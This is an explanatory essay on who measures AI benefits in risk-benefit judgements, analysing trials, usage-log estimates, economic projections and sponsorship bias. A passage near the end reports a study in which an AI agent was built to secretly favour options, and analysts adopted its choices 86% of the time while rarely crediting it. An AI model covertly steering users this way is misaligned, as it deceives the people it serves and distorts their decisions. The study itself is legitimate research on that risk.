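# Who measures the benefits when AI risks are weighed against AI benefits

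## Weighing AI risks against benefits, and who supplies the figures

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, concluded in its *Risk Report* that its work so far passes a "societal cost-benefit test". The report is more than a hundred pages long, and about four of those pages cover benefits.

A risk-benefit determination is a decision-maker's stated judgement that an AI system's benefits do or do not justify its risks. People make these determinations when deciding whether a system belongs on the market, in a hospital, on a road or in a government office. Anthropic also uses the term. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary rulebook behind the risk report, the company has to explain "whether, and if so why" it thinks the benefits justify the risks it has found.

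The company that sells an AI system often has the best access to the figures needed to weigh its risks against its benefits. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes a field built around avoiding harm, in which the measurement of benefit has "no equivalent maturity". *Regulating AI* (2026) found that US state committees discussed benefits in much more depth than risks. These findings are compatible, since people can discuss benefits at length even if nobody has measured them.

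### The parts of a weighing

A determination needs a benefit estimate, a harm estimate, a counterfactual for each, and a rule for comparing the results.

A benefit estimate is a figure for the good a system does, such as hours saved, errors avoided or output gained. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI system. It is easy to get wrong when estimating benefits, because people can see the tool's output but not the work someone would have done without it. In *The Agentic Automation Canvas* (2026), a template for planning automation projects, the planner records a baseline and an expected value, then subtracts the minutes people spend overseeing the system from the gross time saved. Suppose a memo takes an hour by hand, or twenty minutes with AI plus fifteen minutes of checking. The gross saving is forty minutes and the net saving is twenty-five. A vendor who quotes the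 forty minutes gives an accurate gross figure but overstates the benefit by a factor of 1.6.

Even the net figure can measure speed instead of value. A speed gain is how much faster people finish tasks, while a value gain is how much more worthwhile work they produce. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, but it does not matter much to the project. METR therefore expects speed figures to be higher than value figures. Part of the problem is that "time saved" can be calculated in two ways. One can ask how long the tasks a person did with AI last month would have taken by hand, dashboards included, or how much faster that person now does the tasks they would have done anyway. The first method usually gives a larger figure.

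Estimating harm also requires a counterfactual. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a scenario such as a cyberattack and uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate how each step would go without language models. It then adds the effect of the models. The procedure fits less well where people lose control of an AI system, because that scenario has no AI-free version to start from. For rare and very large harms, analysts often work with expected damage, which is the probability of each harm times its size, summed over all harms. Anthropic makes rough estimates of this kind for some threats and reasons informally about others. Such judgements are open to dispute. For example, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding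 that this risk was very low.

The simplest rule for weighing risks against benefits is that total benefits must exceed total harms. Some safety rules leave benefits out. GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation whose French initials stand for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art, however useful it is. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against criteria set in advance and measured from a stable baseline. Developers of the most advanced AI mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards.

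A rule also has to cover missing figures by assigning the burden of proof to one side, which loses if it cannot support its claim. In practice, a figure that nobody has collected tends to be counted as zero. This puts the burden on the system's critics if the figure would have measured a harm, and on the people who want to use the system if it would have measured a benefit.

### Marginal and absolute risk

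*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines absolute risk as the total risk and marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to some baseline. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data for estimating absolute risk.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several that AI companies might use: a human doing the same task, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* groups them into a "pre-AI" baseline (for instance, only the technology of 2023) and a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available, and notes that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean. The choice matters because small increases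 compound. If ten models come out in succession and each raises the risk by 5% over the previous one, every release passes a test that allows a 5% increase over the previous model, yet by the tenth the risk is 63% higher than at the start. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect.

As of October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted at least six companies whose safety policies referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models as a baseline: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. There is a sensible argument for this, since one company's stricter safeguards may do little to reduce total risk if an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already in circulation. But the argument assumes that the company can judge a rival's safeguards from outside. It also assumes that harm does not grow with the number of people using the less protected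 models, which looks false for harms such as bad health advice. Williams and colleagues add that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Not all companies define marginal risk and absolute risk the same way. In its risk report, Anthropic defines marginal risk as the risk its systems add to the risks from other developers' systems, and absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices.

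Benefits, like risks, can be marginal or absolute, though people seldom use those words for them. Anthropic's benefits section covers only the company's "differential impacts" beyond those of the industry as a whole, which at least matches a marginal reading of the risks. It is easy to mix the two. Suppose a coding assistant saves ten hours a month compared with having no AI, and one hour a month compared with a rival product already on sale. Weighing the ten hours against only the harm the assistant adds to the rival's uses two different counterfactuals and overstates the benefit tenfold.

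### Four questions about independence

In a developer study, the company that makes the system designs, runs or co-writes the research. In a commissioned study, a company with a stake in the result pays someone else to do the work. In an independent study, the developer does not control the funding, design, data or publication. Many studies fall between these categories, so it is more useful to ask who paid, who designed the study, who held the data and who could stop publication. Medical journals have asked for much the same information for years. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), in *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, requires authors to describe the sponsor's role in the design, data, analysis and writing, and any restrictions on submitting the work for publication.

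Money is the source of bias whose effect is best documented. Sponsorship bias is the tendency of studies paid for by a product's maker to favour the product. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language technology, cites an analysis of nutrition science in which studies with full industry funding were seven times more likely than those with none to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. This can happen without anyone cheating. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe "industrial selection", in which a company chooses to fund scientists whose views and methods already suit it and otherwise leaves them alone. Salaries and shares count as money too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that an article on AI policy did not disclose the for-profit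 industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors.

Whoever designs a study chooses the participants, the outcome, the time span and the statistical cut-off, and each choice can bias the result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of a study by X, then called Twitter, of whether crowd-sourced fact-checks slow misinformation. The researchers measured engagement with a post only after a fact-check had appeared on it, by which time most of the sharing was over. Measuring total sharing before and after would have led to a very different conclusion. In another example, Meta researchers accepted a well-being benefit if chance alone would produce such a result less than 10% of the time. Meta's work with outside academics on possible harms to the 2020 US election used much stricter corrections. Under those, a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform did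 not count as significant, though before correction the probability of such a result by chance alone was 1.5%. Strict corrections are good practice when a study tests many outcomes, but applying them only to harms makes harms harder to establish than benefits.

ICMJE (2026) wants sponsored research agreements to guarantee authors access to the data. When a team includes both academic and non-academic authors, it wants at least one academic author to have accessed the primary data. Access to data may be the hardest condition to meet for AI, because the records of how people use a system are on the developer's servers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a world where only oil companies held the data on fossil fuels and climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private.

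The power to stop publication is the least visible of the four. Scientists at technology companies generally need approval to publish. If the approvers allow high benefit estimates and block low ones, the published average will be too high even when every published paper is accurate. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relayed a report in *Wired* that OpenAI had grown "more guarded" about negative findings from its economic research team, and that at least two employees had left over it. *Wired*'s four sources were anonymous. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, in a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

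A university affiliation does not establish that a paper is independent of AI companies. OpenAI's Economist in Residence programme, for example, brings professors onto its research team part-time to lead their own work and contribute to the company's. A paper from that programme might be independent in its design but much less so in its data. A study that a company pays for but does not otherwise control may deserve more trust than an unfunded study built on figures the company chose to release. An independent study can still be small, badly designed or two model generations out of date.

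### How two distortions combine

The following example is illustrative and its numbers are invented. Let B be a system's true benefit and H its true harm, in the same units. Suppose the available studies overstate benefits by a factor k and capture only a fraction d of the harms. The decision-maker then sees a benefit of kB and a harm of dH, and approves the system if kB > dH. Rearranged, the system passes whenever

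B/H > d/k

When the figures are accurate, k and d both equal 1, and a system passes only if it does more good than harm. When benefits are reported at twice their true value (k = 2) and harms at half (d = 0.5), a system passes if its true benefit is more than a quarter of its true harm. For example, a system with a true benefit of 30 and a true harm of 100 is reported as 60 against 50, so it passes.

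Neither error has to be extreme. The memo above reached a k of 1.6 just by leaving out the time for checking. For d, an estimated yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 is half a true chance of 1 in 10,000, and past records can't show which is right for an event that has never happened. The two errors also multiply. A decision-maker who suspected this could require benefits to exceed harms by a safety margin, but the margin would have to be 3.2-fold to cancel these errors. If k and d were equal, they would cancel without a margin, which is one reason it matters whether both sides face the same standard, as well as whether each standard is high.

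The same formula can block a useful system. Suppose a system's true benefit is 100 and its true harm is 10, with the harm fully measured (d = 1). The benefit is spread thinly over many people, and the only study covers one small group and finds 5 units of it. The unmeasured 95 count as zero, so k is 0.05 and the bar rises to 20. The system does ten times more good than harm, but it fails because its measured benefit is 5 and its measured harm is 10. If nobody has measured any benefit, k is zero and any measured harm makes the system fail. Better benefit studies would therefore let some systems pass and keep others out.

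In real cases, benefits and harms rarely share a unit, and they often fall on different people. No one knows k and d in advance either. The practical way to estimate k is to compare what different kinds of study find about the same benefit.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

- Benchmarks are standardised tests of a model, and they answer the question of how often it gets a given set of tasks right. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, examine GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They find that a high score supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in three sciences, but largely fails to support claims of general graduate-level reasoning. A benchmark score alone has no counterfactual, so it cannot serve as a benefit estimate.
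- Randomised trials are experiments in which chance decides who, or which task, gets the AI system. They answer the question of whether access to it changed the outcome for these people on these tasks. The group without AI supplies the counterfactual. Trials are expensive, and METR expects them to become more so as working without AI takes more and more extra effort.
- A self-report is a person's own estimate of how much AI helped. It answers the question of what users believe they have gained, and it can reach matters that are hard to measure in any other way.
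- Usage data from a deployed system answer the question of what people do with it, across a far wider range of tasks than any trial. They are prone to selection effects, distortions that arise because the people or tasks studied differ from those left out. Surveys have the same weakness: only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its 2026 survey responded.
- Work records and national statistics answer the question of whether output, hours or quality changed across a firm or an economy, though attributing the change to AI takes further argument.
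- Safety records, such as crash counts for driverless cars or missed diagnoses in a clinic, answer the question of whether harm fell compared with whatever the system replaced. Much depends on the comparison group. Human drivers on all roads in all weather are a poor baseline for cars that run only in a few mapped cities.

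## Benefit studies by AI developers and those they fund

In 2023 Sida Peng and colleagues, from Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and MIT, published a trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. They hired 95 freelance programmers, randomly gave about half of them Copilot, and asked everyone to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took.

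The experiment was sound, and the figure is probably about right for that task. But a small web server is a favorable test case, because it starts from an empty file, the internet is full of examples, and automatic tests show when it is finished. Much professional programming means changing a large body of code that other people wrote. The sample was also small, so the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well, was wide, from 21% to 89%.

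Developers get their benefit figures from trials like this one, from logs of customer use, from experts who grade a model's output, and from reports they pay consultancies to write. In each case somebody has to choose the tasks, the comparison and the unit of benefit, and these choices can change the figure several-fold even when everyone involved is honest.

### Trials

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, tested ChatGPT on its own staff. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some consultants ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The control group got training of the same length in Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. Each consultant then attempted two of three 90-minute data science tasks. Six of the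 eight authors worked at BCG and one at OpenAI, whose economic research team helped design the tasks.

The consultants with ChatGPT scored higher by 49 percentage points on the coding task, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. The researchers chose tasks that lay outside a consultant's normal skills and that ChatGPT could explain well but not solve alone. That is a sensible way to study whether AI helps people take on new kinds of work, but a chatbot is likely to help most on such tasks, so the 49-point gain is weak evidence of how much it helps in a consultant's ordinary week. The abstract reports 573 participants, but the introduction describes a trial with 986 consultants and 487 who submitted work for scoring. If struggling participants gave up more often in one group than in the other, the gap in scores would misstate ChatGPT's effect.

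The paper also reports less flattering results. When the consultants had to answer technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it did no better than the control group. They were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve. A firm that wants finished analyses benefits for as long as it keeps the subscription, but a firm that hoped to train its staff would have gained nothing measurable.

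Anthropic's trial of Claude Code, published in December 2026, followed people doing their own work instead of a set task. Claude Code is a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on the user's computer with little supervision. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) summarizes the working paper, *Coding Agents in the Social Sciences*, by Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026), the trial began with 1,208 quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada. The team set aside 248 who already used coding agents and followed them separately. Of the remaining 960, a random 400 got two free months of the subscription that includes Claude Code, worth about $200, and 560 served as the control group. The team preregistered its outcomes, committing before the results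 came in to what it would measure.

MIT's business school paid for the trial, and Anthropic supplied the accounts and the computing credits for the analysis, the Korean journalist 송 reported in *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (2026). It still counts as a developer study because of who wrote it. Massenkoff works at Anthropic, and Wilmers, on leave from MIT, took a paid post there partway through.

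After six months, the researchers with Claude Code had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. Their combined count of working papers, journal submissions and resubmissions was 3.5% higher, with a confidence interval from 6.4% lower to 14.5% higher. Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's own models, graded the papers and found almost no difference in quality between the two groups.

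The headlines, including Anthropic's, were that the scientists started more projects and produced no more papers. The data support both claims less firmly than that. The interval for papers extends to 14.5%, so the data are consistent with a rise in papers as large as the rise in projects, and also with a modest fall. Six months is also a short time in academic publishing, and many projects begun in the spring would not be ready to submit by the autumn. The 14% rise in projects is based on the scientists' own reports. It also counts only projects started, so it is closer to a speed gain than a value gain.

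Projects might pile up unfinished, plausibly because AI speeds up coding while researchers may more often be held back by getting data and by writing. The group with Claude Code used AI more than the control group for cleaning data (34% against 25%), for analysis (42% against 35%) and for testing results under other assumptions (39% against 28%). Among those not using coding agents, however, 송 found that 56% named getting data as at least a moderate constraint and 49% named writing, against 34% for cleaning data and coding. In the group with Claude Code, 55% said coding had become faster or easier, and only 6% said they had more time to think or write.

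Members of the control group could buy a coding agent themselves, and by the end of the trial 27% of them used one regularly, compared with 46% of the group given free access. The 14% is therefore the effect of a free offer when Claude Code and rival tools are already on sale. That is closer to a marginal benefit than an absolute one, which suits a company that reports its marginal risks. The effect on someone who takes up the tool could be much larger than the average across everyone who got the offer.

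Without random assignment, Anthropic might have published results like those for the 248 early adopters. After adjustment for their background, they started 24% more projects than the control group and produced 27% more papers, with better quality scores. Anthropic had already found a similar pattern in its survey of 1,260 social scientists, *Coding agents in the social sciences* (May 2026), in which users of coding agents posted more working papers. The early adopters' advantage in papers is about eight times the 3.5% found in the trial. Some of that advantage could be real, since they had used the tools for longer and across more stages of research. The trial's paper attributes it mainly to selection, because productive researchers pick up new tools early.

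Preregistration was also useful here. Among scientists who had spent more time coding than writing before the trial, those with Claude Code produced 23.6% more papers. The study labelled this unplanned comparison exploratory. Without a public plan, a team under pressure for a good headline could have led with it.

### Estimates from usage logs

AI developers can estimate benefits from records of millions of conversations, whereas a trial covers a few hundred people. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used 100,000 of these records. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would need to do the task without AI and how long the user had spent on it with AI. The time saving is the difference between the two, as a percentage of the time needed without AI. On average, the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours without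 AI, and the saving was about 80%.

In the study's most extreme case, people finished curriculum planning in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours by hand, a saving of 96%. If the teacher then spent another hour outside the chat correcting the plan and fitting it to the class, the saving would fall to 74%, and the job would be 3.8 times as fast instead of almost 25 times. Claude was told to allow for the time people spent reviewing its output, but a transcript doesn't show what the user did after closing the window. Anthropic acknowledged this, and added that randomised trials had typically found smaller savings: 56%, 40%, 26%, 14%, and in some cases a loss of time.

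Anthropic ran two checks on Claude's time estimates. It varied the wording of the question and got similar answers. It also tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks for which open-source projects had recorded the actual time. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the estimates put the tasks in the right order of length, and 0 would mean no relation. Claude scored 0.44 from a title and a short description, compared with 0.50 for the human developers, who knew the code.

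That is a respectable result for Claude, but it shows only how well Claude ranks tasks by length, and the benefit estimate depends on the lengths themselves. If Claude doubled all its estimates, the correlation would stay the same and the apparent savings would grow. There are signs of an error in that direction, because Claude overestimated short tasks and overestimated overall. The software tasks also checked only Claude's estimates of the time needed without AI, not its estimates of the time users had spent.

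The comparison also assumes that a professional would otherwise have done the work. That is a fair assumption for an accountant's monthly report. But a person who would never have hired a lawyer to read a lease has not saved two hours of legal work, even if the advice is worth something.

Other groups have taken up the same measure. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) expresses Anthropic's two quantities as a ratio, so an 80% saving becomes a factor of five. METR noted that agents make the logs harder to read, because when a user's agent starts further agent sessions, its messages can look as if a person had typed them. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, since long-running work by agents makes up a growing share of sessions.

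Log studies can also describe use without estimating a benefit. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of requests, the scientists came back to clarify, check or revise the answer, and simple before-and-after estimates tend to miss the time this takes. The paper also reports that 98% of the scientists who answered a survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is a forecast by people who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

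### From minutes saved to economic growth

Economy-wide claims usually start from a short piece of arithmetic known as Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten. In its simplest form:

gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI affects tasks that make up 10% of the economy's costs and makes each of them 20% cheaper, the economy gains about 2%. Nearly all the disagreement is over the share of costs affected and the size of the savings.

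In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.66% over ten years. He took about 20% of work, weighted by its value, to be exposed to AI, and estimated that businesses would find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within the decade, or 4.6% of all work. He averaged two early trials to get a 27% saving in labour costs, then reduced it to 14.4% because labour is only part of what a task costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives the 0.66%. Even this sceptical estimate depends on a developer's work, because the exposure ratings came from a paper that OpenAI researchers co-wrote.

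Anthropic used the same general method and arrived at an increase of 1.8% a year. It used Claude to estimate the time saved on each task and the share of working time each occupation spends on it, then weighted each task by its share of US wages. It assumed no gain for tasks outside the sample, which is cautious. But it applied the full gain to every US worker who does a sampled task, on the assumption that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years.

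The two results measure different quantities. Anthropic's 1.8% is annual growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Acemoglu's 0.66% is growth over ten years in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Labour productivity rises faster because firms also buy more equipment. Anthropic converts its estimate to about 1.1% a year in total factor productivity, which is roughly 11% over the decade and about 16 times Acemoglu's estimate. Comparing 1.8 with 0.66 directly would make Anthropic's estimate look less than three times as large.

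A rough back-calculation splits the sixteenfold gap into the share of wages affected and the gain per task. Anthropic measures the gain on a task as the natural logarithm of the speed-up, so a task that becomes five times as fast gains 1.61. If every affected task gained that much, affected tasks would have to cover about 11% of the wage bill to raise labour productivity by 18% over ten years. That is 2.4 times Acemoglu's 4.6%. The rest of the gap, a factor of nearly seven, comes from the gain per task. Part of that factor comes from the logarithm, which is correct if people do proportionally more of whatever becomes cheaper. Under Acemoglu's approach, an 80% saving in labour time would count as 0.8 before being scaled down. Most of the factor, though, comes from the difference between the 80% from chat transcripts and the 27% from trials.

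Acemoglu's 27% comes from tools of the first ChatGPT generation, and Anthropic assumed that AI would stay at its late-2025 level for ten years. This lowers both estimates, but the chat transcripts may still have overstated the saving.

Anthropic revised its own figure within about two months. For the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, it used a million conversations from its consumer product, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to connect their own software to Claude. To account for failed tasks, it multiplied the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate. A further calculation accounted for bottlenecks, the essential parts of a job that AI does not speed up. For example, a teacher may prepare lessons faster but still spend the same hours in the classroom.

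| Assumption in Anthropic's January 2026 calculation | Added labour productivity growth, percentage points a year |
| --- | --- |
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 (Claude.ai), 1.0 (API) |
| Allowing for bottlenecks | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Allowing for both | 0.8 (Claude.ai), 0.6 (API) |
| Workers shift easily towards the tasks AI speeds up | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Original method, counting even very rare tasks | about 5 |

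Together, the two corrections reduce the estimate to between a third and a half of the original, which would still be five to seven times Acemoglu's after conversion. The correction for failures is probably too small, because it counts failed attempts as saving no time when they often waste some.

For the last row, the analysts had a million conversations and had to decide how often a task must appear before they counted it. A footnote explains that they chose a minimum of 0.02% of conversations because it reproduces the earlier 1.8%, so the match between the two samples doesn't confirm the estimate. With only the 15-conversation minimum that Anthropic's privacy rules require, the estimate would have been about 5%. The analysts had a reason for their choice, because the same privacy rule had imposed a similar minimum of 0.015% on the first, smaller sample. The 5% estimate is also hardly believable,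 because it assumes that 15 conversations in a million are enough to show that AI speeds up a task for everyone who does it. But a reader who saw only the headline figure wouldn't know that changing the cut-off could nearly triple it.

Anthropic has since moved towards publishing ranges. Its *Scenarios for our Economic Future* lets readers enter how capable they expect AI to be and how widely they expect people to use it, and a model then works out what the economy would look like in 2030. In scenarios where growth is up to about double its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. In the fastest scenarios, society is far richer, but knowledge workers face worse wages and job prospects. Figures presented this way are harder to use in a cost-benefit judgement, because they show harms alongside benefits and make no claim about which scenario is likely.

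### Expert grading

For GDPval, released in September 2025, OpenAI recruited professionals in 44 occupations, from nurses to financial analysts, to write tasks based on their own jobs. Each task has a finished product, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other experts from the same occupation compare a model's version with the human one without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's version to be as good or better.

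At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI published this result even though a rival's model came first. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 71% for its own GPT-5.2, so a benefit estimate based on the launch score would have been badly out of date within three months.

OpenAI also calculated that models did the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the experts, but cautioned that this left out the human work of checking and using the results. The benefit depends on that work. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours, reviewing the model's version takes the expert one hour, and 29% of versions fall short and need redoing from scratch. The expected time is 1 + 0.29 × 7, or about three hours. The expert works a little over twice as fast, which is a large gain but far less than a hundredfold.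 If the expert misses some of the bad versions, the task takes less time but the quality of the work falls.

Ties also count in the model's favour, which is reasonable for testing whether AI can replace a piece of work but generous for testing whether it improves one. The tasks come with a clear brief and the right files, and getting those is a large part of many jobs. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who use AI test scores in research, product development and policy. A low score could keep a model from being used, but a high score did not guarantee its use, and the people in product and policy jobs often found the scores inadequate for real decisions. The paper cites a study of five AI tools in an American hospital, none of which performed as well as its accuracy against expert-labelled data had suggested. GDPval is much closer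 to real work than the tests those people had in mind, but it doesn't measure what happens after someone hands in the document.

### Reports that companies pay for

Microsoft paid the research firm Forrester for a 2025 study of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software. Forrester calls this kind of study *Total Economic Impact* and sells it to many technology companies. Its analysts interview customers, combine the answers into an imaginary "composite" company, convert the time employees save into wages, and subtract the cost of licences and training. For Copilot, they calculated a return on investment of 116% over three years, meaning benefits were 2.16 times costs. Forrester keeps editorial control, but in these studies the client supplies the names of the customers to interview, so customers who tried the product and dropped it are unlikely to be included.

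For another Microsoft-funded study in 2024, the market research firm IDC surveyed more than 4,000 business leaders and reported an average return of $3.70 for every dollar spent on generative AI. The respondents, who had often approved the spending, estimated the return themselves. Google has also paid for forecasts, including one by the consultancy Public First, which calculated in 2023 that AI could create more than £400 billion of value for the British economy by 2030.

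These reports can help a buyer list costs and savings to check. They are a poor basis for a risk-benefit determination, because they put money values on gains to the customer and none on harms to anyone else. They also have no control group. If a company did well after buying an AI assistant in 2024, other factors may have been responsible, and an interviewee cannot separate their effects from the assistant's.

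### How much sponsorship shifts the results

Medicine has the best measurements of sponsorship bias. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical research. The papers compared drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers with studies that had other funders. Manufacturer-funded studies reported favourable results 27% more often and favourable conclusions 34% more often, and their conclusions agreed less often with their own results.

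The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, such as proper randomization, and did somewhat better at keeping participants and staff unaware of who got which treatment. So the bias probably comes from choices those checks don't catch, such as a weak rival treatment, a convenient outcome or a decision not to publish. The AI studies have equivalents of the first two. BCG used tasks that ChatGPT could help with most, and the Copilot trial timed a short task with a definite end.

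The 27% figure should not be applied to AI. It describes how often studies come out in the sponsor's favour, but a decision-maker needs to know how much they overstate the benefit. Drug makers also have to register many of their trials and submit the data to regulators. AI developers have no such general duty, so bias in AI studies could well be larger. Nutrition research, where the gap is sevenfold, also has looser rules than drug research.

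Still, developers can do some studies that nobody else could. Outside economists cannot read a million conversations with Claude, and giving them the transcripts would violate users' privacy. Anthropic has let three outside research groups design their own studies of aggregate Claude usage, though the analysis ran through Anthropic's tool. Developers can also work quickly. The Claude Code trial took about nine months from launch to published paper, and models improve so fast that slower research may describe a product no longer on sale. And developers can afford to give away hundreds of subscriptions, or to study their models in everyday medical care, as OpenAI did with the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health.

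AI developers do publish results that are unfavourable to them. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reported a randomised trial with 52 software developers, in which those who had AI help scored lower on comprehension. The exception was people who asked the AI to explain things instead of handing it the work. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, two of them at Anthropic and one in its fellowship programme, gave 50 data analysts an AI agent that secretly favoured one of two defensible options at each step, chosen by coin flip. The analysts went with the agent's preference on 86% of the analytical decisions, against the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

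That finding is a problem for benefit research because analysts now use AI agents to study the effects of AI. Anthropic used Claude to estimate the time savings, divide up each occupation's working week, and grade the social scientists' papers. Claude could bias the results even if it does not favour Anthropic. If it tends to overestimate how long jobs take by hand, every figure that relies on its estimates will be skewed in the same direction, and a second study with the same model will appear to confirm the first.

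Anthropic and OpenAI have published some unwelcome findings, which is good evidence that they do not suppress all of them. This does not show how much they withhold, and accounts of OpenAI growing more guarded about negative economic findings suggest that the amount may change with management. Preregistration is a partial remedy, because outsiders can see when a trial in a public registry is never published. It worked for the Claude Code trial, whose researchers had listed papers as an outcome before they knew that the result would be flat. Usage-log studies rarely have a similar safeguard. Their analysts have all the data from the start and can quickly try several cut-offs and choose which one to publish.

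## Randomised trials outside the developer's control

In early 2025 METR paid 16 experienced programmers to work through 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI on some tasks and without it on others. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR designed the trial, collected the records and later released the data without depending on a company that sells the tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. METR used the same design again six months later and had problems with it.

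### METR's first trial

The participants worked on open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average the projects contained over a million lines of code, and the programmers had contributed to them for five years. Each task went through the same steps:

1. The developer listed real jobs waiting in the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours.
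2. For each job, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that job.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen. If the coin allowed AI, the developer could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.
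5. The developer submitted the code for the project's usual review, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported the total time.

The list had to come before the coin flip because otherwise AI could change what counted as a task. Some earlier trials counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and found gains of 14% to 51%. Those counts can rise without more work getting done, since AI tends to write longer code and a developer can split one change into two.

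The tasks ranged from minutes to hours, so a simple average would mostly reflect the longest ones. METR therefore compared times on a logarithmic scale, where a 20% change counts the same for a ten-minute task as for a five-hour one. The model was

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the coin flip assigned the task to allow AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else. β is the effect of AI, and exp(β) − 1 is the proportional change in time, so a β of 0.174 means that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

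The model includes the forecast because it predicts how hard a task is, and developers made it before the coin flip could influence them. By chance, the AI group got slightly harder tasks, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the other group. Comparing average times without adjusting for the forecasts would have shown a 34% slowdown.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. The lower end is close to zero, and a method that also accounts for chance in which 16 developers took part gives a somewhat wider interval. The trial is therefore strong evidence that these developers were not getting the large savings other studies had found, and weaker evidence that AI slowed them down. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted, on average, a saving of almost 40%, which is far outside the interval. The developers also thought AI had made them faster.

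Becker and colleagues tested the slowdown they found in several ways, and it mostly held up. For tasks with screen recordings, the length of the recordings gave a 25% slowdown, compared with 24% from the developers' own time reports. About 12% of all tasks never got a final review, but the estimate stayed between 14% and 23% even under extreme assumptions about how long those reviews would have taken. Developers broke the rules in only three of 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden.

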